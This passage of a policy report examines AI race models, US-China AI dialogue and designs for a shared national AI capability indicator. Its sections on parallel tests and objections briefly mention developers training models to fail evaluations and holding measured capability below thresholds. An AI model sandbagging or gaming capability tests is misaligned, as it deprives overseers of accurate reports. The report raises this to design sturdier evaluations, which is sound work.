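Here *m* stands for decisiveness. When *m* is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning, so cutting corners gains a country very little. When *m* is 20, the same lead gives a 98 percent chance. As *m* becomes very large, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

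When countries' capabilities are published, those that learn they are far apart compete less, but those that learn they are close cut back on safety. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, the harm outweighed the benefit when *m* was above about 6, the value at which a lead of 0.2 wins 77 percent of the time. Below that, the benefit was larger. Public figures are therefore more dangerous than private ones only in races where a small lead is close to decisive.

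Nobody knows the value of *m* for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure. They suggest that governments will probably believe *m* is high when they expect quick and certain progress. In 2023 they warned against hype because experts thought transformative AI was still decades away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many people now expect AI that matches humans at most mental tasks within a decade. If governments come to share that view, the model will offer weaker support for publishing a narrow gap.

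Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either country's tests can cause a disaster, not just the winner's. Both countries are then less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version probably describes AI better than the basic model, since companies in both countries test and release powerful systems.

They illustrate the model with the Cold War missile race. In their account, the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles to make the United States give up, but offered no proof, so the Americans feared they were behind and raced. They suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented this, though the American build-up after 1961 counts against that suggestion. The example also fits the model poorly, because the model is about cutting corners on safety and the missile race was mainly about the number of missiles.

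### Laggards that gamble

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) shows that a wide, known gap can be the most dangerous kind, although the models so far make it look safe. In this model, two countries learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a country can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

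A laggard has only a crude version of the technology, which it doesn't yet know how to make safe. In one example, each attempt to use the crude version carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, but a laggard that catches up can get the same performance at a risk of 1 percent. While it is behind, the laggard gambles on the crude version if enmity is high and that version has a reasonable chance of winning, so catching up lowers the risk of disaster. If enmity is moderate or the crude version is too weak, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so closing the gap raises the risk.

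This model differs from the earlier ones in what the laggard can do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laggard that is far enough behind cannot win without taking more risk than winning is worth, so the leader can ignore it. In this model, the laggard can win outright with an inferior system, and the leader may hurry to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. A country four to eight months behind in AI looks more like a capable laggard than a hopeless one. But that would matter only if a slightly older system could still win a lasting advantage, and nobody has shown that it could.

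Stafford and colleagues assume that each country always knows where the other stands, so their model can't show whether secrecy would be better. They also advise against using their results to justify widening or narrowing the gap between countries, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In all three models, lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous.

### Four kinds of information

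The race models are mostly about capability, but governments also want to know how hard a rival is trying, what it would do with a lead, and how careful it is. These facts can have different effects on a race.

The models show that capability figures can either ease or intensify a race. Rivals may also need these figures to strike a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize for winning is high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between them. This kind of planning already draws on published estimates. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an American lead of about seven months when working out what signatories would want from an agreement.

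Information about effort covers spending, chips, training runs and official plans. The most reassuring conclusion American analysts reached in 1961 was that Soviet leaders had chosen in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If Beijing could prove that, American officials would have less reason to hurry, however many months separated the two countries' AI capabilities. The same kind of information might alarm Beijing, because about seven times as much new AI compute has gone to the United States as to China since 2022.

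Intentions are harder to prove than capabilities. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An honest statement of its current aims would not be enough, because overwhelming power would bring new temptations and a later government might have different aims. Besides information, rivals would therefore want commitments that the United States could not break without harming itself, or could not break at all.

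Patell and Guest think that reassurance is easier when rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible and whether the United States is on track to get it. A shared capability indicator could remove some of that doubt. If it showed a large and growing American lead, China might want much stronger guarantees than it would have accepted before.

Information about safety seems the most likely to ease a race, and Sheehan's argument for mutual awareness depends on it. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that visibly takes more care than its lead allows gives the laggard a reason to overtake. And in the model by Stafford and colleagues, safer technology can lead to more disasters, because countries start using systems they had held back. With enmity at 0.3, for example, a laggard uses its most powerful version when the risk of each attempt is below about 17 percent, but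 waits when the risk is somewhat higher. Telling a rival how to make a dangerous system slightly safer could therefore make a disaster more likely, though telling it how to make the system much safer would help.

### Sabotage and panic

The race models measure the risk of an accident, but governments also worry about war. Two countries may go to war because each expects to win, and Rendall and colleagues think AI makes this mistake more likely. AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger. An accurate figure that both believed might therefore reduce the risk of war, even if it raised the risk of an accident by encouraging them to cut corners on safety.

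Better information could also help a government decide when to attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that if a state sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance, it will sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by force. Fear of sabotage would then discourage such bids. The theory works only if states can see what their rivals are doing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often can't.

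A state can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and attack without cause. Or they might learn too late of a new model design that needed few chips. The AI Frontiers article lists several reasons to expect such errors. Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, advances may come too suddenly for anyone to react, and the work is spread over many laboratories. Spying to fill the gaps can itself cause a crisis, partly because a spy who can monitor a project can probably also steal from it.

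Whether a shared indicator would help depends on what governments already fear. Suppose a country would lose 100 points if its rival reached superintelligence first, and that sabotage always works but would make the country lose 30 points from the retaliation. The country will sabotage its rival if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that the rival is about to succeed.

| Chance the country gives its rival, without an indicator | What it does without an indicator | What it does with a perfect indicator |
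|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never attacks | Attacks in one case out of five |
| 40% | Always attacks | Attacks in two cases out of five |

A perfect indicator would reassure a government that overestimates its rival's capability and alarm a government that underestimates it. But real indicators mostly cover released models, and a government considering sabotage would care most about unreleased ones. A country that feared an attack would also have good reason to make itself look weak, as the AI Frontiers article points out, so a low score would do little to reassure its rival.

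Patell and Guest note that researchers also disagree widely about how likely such attacks are, with Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who consider preventive conflict most likely. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If he is right, falling behind in AI would be less frightening and sabotage less tempting.

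### How governments have reacted to a changing gap

The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 is the clearest case of a government misjudging the AI gap with a rival. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them, according to AI Frontiers. They had underestimated China, so better information would have alarmed them sooner.

R1's effect on policy is hard to determine. The United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip three months after R1's release, but it was already limiting chip exports and might have done so anyway. CAISI's early test results for R1 went unpublished for months, so they can't have shaped the public debate.

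The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 is also weak evidence about the effect of gap figures. Americans cited the model to support very different policies, often on the first day, when careful estimates of the lag were only starting to appear. People were responding to the news that a Chinese model was very good, and would probably have said much the same whether the lag was one month or five.

Belief in a wide lead has not obviously made American officials more relaxed either. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. Epoch AI later calculated that China had been 14 months behind in May of that year, the longest lag in its data. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as insisting both that the United States is leading China and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the model by Armstrong and colleagues,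 a leader that is further ahead takes more care over safety, but these officials treated the lead as something to protect, much as Kennedy did with missiles.

An experiment could give similar groups of officials the same briefing, changing only the stated gap in AI capability between their country and a rival, say two, eight or fourteen months. Each group would then say how long it would delay a powerful model for safety checks. This would be a better test than a few public statements, because officials may talk about racing while allowing more time for tests in private. Some groups could also be told that the rival was testing its models carefully. If the answers barely changed with the size of the gap but changed a lot with the information about testing, governments would have more to gain from sharing safety practices than from agreeing on who is ahead.

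## Designs for indicators that rivals could share

American and Chinese researchers have proposed several plans for their countries to share information about AI. Most cover safety practices, incident warnings and definitions. None appears to specify a complete shared indicator of capability, including its tests, its operator and a way to check the results. Existing methods suggest four ways to build one, and each fails in a different way.

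### Plans for sharing information

The most modest plan is in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026). They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find. The talks would begin with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither country would have to concede anything. Each would take precautions for its own reasons and tell the other about them, an approach they call "parallel," borrowing Sheehan's word.

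They reject two more ambitious ideas. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. Both ideas would need more measurement than an exchange of good practice would, because a government that accepts a limit will want to know whether its rival is complying.

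The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the talks in September 2026 produce an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on testing and restrictions, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which wanted the talks to separate such threats from ordinary technological competition. CCTV also asked whether the United States should submit its own companies to third-party audits before asking China to restrict its models. The think tank wants the working group to find out what is meant by a Chinese proposal for "joint testing" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

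In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao of Tsinghua University suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel scenario exercises between the countries, a dialogue on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. Xiao worries mainly that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning system for an attack. The suggestions follow the Cold War's confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, which lower the risk of miscalculation. But Xiao also wants to separate managing risks from competing over capabilities, which is a reason to keep a capability figure out of the safety talks.

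The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, made 23 recommendations in 2026 on AI that automates AI research. One is for the United States to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. IFP thinks governments should set thresholds in advance and shift resources away from the riskiest research if developers cross them.

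Guidelines of this kind would probably need an agreed measure of how fast AI is improving. IFP's evidence suggests that agreement would be hard. Anthropic's tests indicated that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's, as of August 2026, showed no recent speed-up. But a measure of speed describes the frontier as a whole, so two governments could accept it without agreeing on who leads. IFP is not neutral about who leads, since it also recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead.

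| Plan | What the countries would share | Would it measure national capability? |
|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Methods of testing and securing models | No |
| Center for American Progress | Warnings, a definition of serious threats, safety research | Only if joint testing followed |
| Xiao | Evaluation methods, exercises, terminology | No |
| IFP | Guidelines on rapid growth, verification methods | It might measure the speed of progress |
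| Fudan University's analysts | Objective assessment of frontier models | Yes |
| Just Security | American and allied tests of Chinese models | Yes, but without China's participation |

Only the last two are explicit proposals to measure capability. Existing trackers such as Epoch AI's could also serve as a common reference without the two governments having to negotiate one.

### The US-China AI dialogue

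Official talks in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and according to MacCarthy and Schonander the discussion drifted into politics and trade. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to try again.

The first new talks took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls them an "AI Dialogue", so Xiao's suggestion of a dialogue on terminology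 seems timely.

The incident channel still lacked basic details in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen if a country fails to report. It also called for the two governments to agree on categories and grades of AI risk. Someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September, so the specifics would have to wait until November.

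The American agenda also included testing. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In an opinion article for Caixin, Gilad Abiri similarly argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong.

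Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026). Bessent said the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Neither account mentions an exchange of testing methods.

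It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting or its results by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have treated the Shenzhen summit as the next exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Capability data does not appear on any published agenda for the dialogue. The Chinese idea of grading risks comes closest, because officials would have to decide which abilities make a model dangerous and how to test for them. The timing is poor for anything more, because three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If American diplomats now asked China to declare its computing power, Beijing would probably suspect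 them of looking for export-control violations. A shared indicator may therefore have a better chance outside the official dialogue, where a quarrel over it would be less likely to damage the incident channel.

### An independent tracker

The simplest design is a public tracker that both governments cite but neither runs. A research group or university consortium could operate it, with Chinese and American researchers choosing the tests together. The operator would collect published scores, run its own tests on released models, and calculate ability scores and lags much as Epoch AI does now.

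Anyone could check the calculations if the operator published its data and code. Chinese and American laboratories could also rerun the tests on open-weight models. The operator would announce changes to its method in advance and recalculate its old figures, as SIPRI does for arms transfers, so that nobody mistook the effect of a new formula for an advance in a country's capability.

This design needs no treaty and could begin with an existing tracker. However, it covers only models that outsiders can use, so a country's figure could jump when a company releases a model it has had for months. Either government could also stop citing the tracker after a bad result without facing any consequences. A tracker that depends on funding from American AI companies will have trouble persuading Beijing of its independence, and one that depends on Chinese state money will have the same trouble in Washington.

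### Parallel national tests

In the next design, each government names a tester, such as CAISI in the United States and a state-backed laboratory in China. Experts from both countries agree on a set of tasks, the software the models will use and a spending limit for each attempt. Both testers then run the same open-weight models, and each also runs its own country's closed models.

To stop a tester from adjusting its results after seeing the other's, each would first publish a cryptographic hash of its results file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The testers would exchange files only after both hashes were public.

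The open-weight models show whether the two testers are measuring the same thing. Even honest testers will get slightly different scores, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model solves a fraction *p* of *n* tasks, and each tester gives it one attempt at each, then about 95 percent of the time their scores should differ by less than

2 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

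When two testers run a model that solves half the tasks, chance will rarely make their scores differ by more than about 14 percentage points with 100 tasks, or 7 with 400. The limit is somewhat lower if some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose the American tester scores Kimi K3 at 52 percent on 400 tasks and the Chinese tester scores it at 49. The difference is within the limit, so their set-ups probably match. If the scores differed by 15 points, the testers should look for a mistake before publishing anything.

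This check does not prove that a tester is honest about its own country's closed models. If the American tester reports a score of 70 percent for a closed model, the tester's accurate score for Kimi K3 is only mild reassurance that the 70 percent is accurate too. The Chinese tester could ask to watch the closed model attempt 40 tasks chosen at random. That would usually expose an exaggeration of 20 points, but not an exaggeration of five points. It would also do little to reveal that a developer had trained its model to fail.

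Keeping the tasks secret is harder still when the testers work for rival governments. Each country could write half of the tasks and hand them over just before the test. Developers might get an early look at the half written in their own country, so the testers should publish separate scores for each half. If Chinese models did much better on the Chinese half and American models did not, either the tasks had leaked or they suited Chinese models, but testers couldn't tell which from the scores alone.

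Both countries have already practiced with a common test, ExploitBench, but they have not agreed on a wider suite. An agreement would most likely fail over the choice of tasks, because each side can predict fairly well which ones its models will pass.

### A neutral evaluator

A neutral evaluator would test both countries' models itself. It could be based in a third country or at an international organisation. Developers would give it access to their closed models with the safeguards switched off, and perhaps to some unreleased models. It would keep the tasks and detailed results private and publish only a broad result.

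Observers from both governments could watch the tests and inspect a sample of the answers. The evaluator could also publish tasks when it replaced them, so that outsiders could judge whether the tasks were fair. With enough access to unreleased models, this would be the only one of the four designs to measure them directly.

Getting that access would be very difficult. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Claude Mythos. In July 2026 the US government was still limiting Mythos 5, a later version, to approved American users. A neutral institute's Chinese observers would raise similar fears.

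Few existing bodies look neutral to both the American and Chinese governments. Britain's AISI tests Chinese models with the American government, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began without China. Even a new institute would face the kind of pressure that changed China's Doing Business rank, since its managers would need money and cooperation from the countries they were scoring. It would also be an attractive target for spies, because it would hold detailed evidence of what both countries' best models can do.

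### Declared computing power

Governments could instead declare each of their data centres above an agreed size, listing its location, electrical capacity and approximate computing power. They would exchange updated lists every few months and report large additions in between.

Satellites can check some of this. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger data centre is 170 megawatts, and given its usual margin of error, any declaration between about 121 and 238 megawatts would be consistent with that. A declaration of 80 megawatts would justify questioning the figure, but not accusing the government of misreporting. The check can catch a missing data centre or a wildly false figure, but it is too rough to catch a government that understates every site by a fifth.

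Chips are harder to verify than power. IFP recommends an American consortium to develop verification technology, places to test it, and a "fully verifiable data center" to show that it works. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power without the other country's help. These could make later declarations easier to check, but the United States has yet to build the technology and institutions.

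If Beijing declared smuggled chips, it would confirm that Chinese buyers had evaded American export controls, but leaving them out could make its declaration too low by about a third, going by Epoch AI's central estimate. The governments might avoid this problem by declaring total computing power for each site without naming the chips or their suppliers. Even then, China would have to trust the United States not to use the list to tighten its controls.

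| Design | What others can observe | Ease of gaming | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tracker | Released models | Fairly easy: train on the tests or hold models back | Almost none |
| Parallel national tests | Open-weight models fully, closed ones partly | Moderate: favour certain tasks or submit a weakened model | Test tasks and some testing methods |
| Neutral evaluator | Any model a developer submits | Moderate: submit a weaker model or put pressure on the evaluator | Abilities of closed models, including dangerous ones |
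| Declared computing power | Large buildings and their power supply | Hard for large sites, easy for small ones and rented chips | Locations, capacity and possibly chip supplies |

A neutral evaluator would require more disclosure from the United States, because most of its best models are closed, while declarations would require more from China, because outsiders know less about its chips. In principle, the governments could exchange access to American models for figures on Chinese computing power, but that would combine the two subjects that MacCarthy and Schonander most want to keep out of the talks. An independent tracker, checked by parallel tests of open-weight models, looks like the only realistic place to start. It would not cover unreleased models, and its publishers would have to state this in every edition.

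### A sample entry

A tracker can describe national AI capability without ranks or single scores. The entry below does this with figures published in 2026. It covers evidence up to 31 July 2026, for publication on 31 October.

| Item | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| General ability of the best released models | The two countries are 3 to 9 months apart | Medium: two estimates are in this band (4.4 and 6 months) and one is below it (1.2 to 1.6 months) |
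| Hacking ability | Companies in both countries have models that can complete a 32-step simulated attack | High that it happened, low on how often it would happen again |
| Computing power | United States: more than half of the world total. China: 5 to 15 percent | Low for China, because of smuggled chips |
| Unreleased models | Unknown in both countries | None |
| Testing before release | United States: voluntary government testing. China: compulsory security assessment for public services | High on the rules, low on how thorough the tests are |

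The bands for the ability row are under 3 months, 3 to 9 months, and over 9 months. The operator reports the band that contains the middle of its three estimates, 4.4 months, and also shows the outlying estimate. Readers learn that China is probably several months behind, but that one respectable method gives a much smaller gap.

A small change near the edge of a band can look large. If the middle estimate fell from 3.1 months to 2.9, the entry would change from "3 to 9" to "under 3" and newspapers would report a dramatic narrowing. The operator could prevent this by changing the band only after two quarterly results in a row fall in the new one, but a real change would then take three months longer to appear.

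The hacking row gives a fact about both countries without comparing them. It leaves out the models' success rates, which were far higher for the best American models than for Kimi K3. A defence planner would want those rates and could find them elsewhere. The row is for officials deciding whether the two countries share a problem, and Kimi K3's single success may be enough for that.

The row on testing describes rules because there is little good evidence of how testing works in practice. The Center for American Progress notes that the American framework for voluntary testing is itself secret, and China's regulator does not publish its assessments. The dialogue could improve this row more easily than any other. If the governments exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects, they could publish how long outside testers had with each major model and whether anyone had the power to delay its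 release.

A three-month delay gives the operator time to repeat surprising results and look for leaked test questions. At the recent pace, the frontier would rise by about three and a half points on Epoch AI's index in that time. The world's stock of computing power would grow by about 27 percent, which is one reason to publish each country's share instead of a total, since shares usually change more slowly.

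### Objections

Some officials will object that a shared indicator helps the other side's spies. This objection is strong for lists of data centres, which could help an enemy choose sabotage targets, and for detailed records of successful cyberattacks. It is weak for a tracker built on public scores, which foreign intelligence services can already read. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials see insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities as a benefit of AI talks. That benefit may persuade Washington to take part, but it could equally deter Beijing. The best protection is to publish broad bands and collect as little secret material as possible, which limits what the operator could leak.

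Another objection is that a common indicator would give a rival undeserved legitimacy. Americans may not want to treat a laboratory under Chinese state control as CAISI's equal. The CCTV post's demand that Washington first audit its own companies suggests that Beijing has a similar complaint. The parallel approach partly answers this objection, because governments can say the same thing without endorsing each other. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, neither country's restraint depended on the other's. The United States also exchanged missile data with the Soviet Union without approving of its government. Still, a joint test suite requires more cooperation than a joint statement, and the objection would be hard to overcome while either country has the other's laboratory on a blacklist.

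If an indicator is published, companies may train for its tests, and a narrow gap between countries may make a race more dangerous. Broad bands reduce both problems because most small improvements would not change a country's entry, but a country near a boundary would still be tempted to manipulate its result. The risk of manipulation would grow if governments attached consequences to the figure, as IFP's thresholds for slowing research would. A developer just below such a threshold would have a strong reason to keep its measured capability there, even if its actual capability were higher. Running an indicator for a year or two without consequences would be safer, because its users could learn how noisy it is before anything depended on it.

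An indicator that is a few months out of date could still help governments make decisions that last for years, such as how much to spend on computing power or whether to negotiate. For those decisions, knowing that the gap has stayed between three and nine months for two years would be more useful than knowing which model came first last week. A three-month-old figure cannot help an official decide what to do about a model released that morning, and governments will keep using their own tests and intelligence for that. Urgent warnings should go through the incident channel, if the two governments can agree on who answers it.
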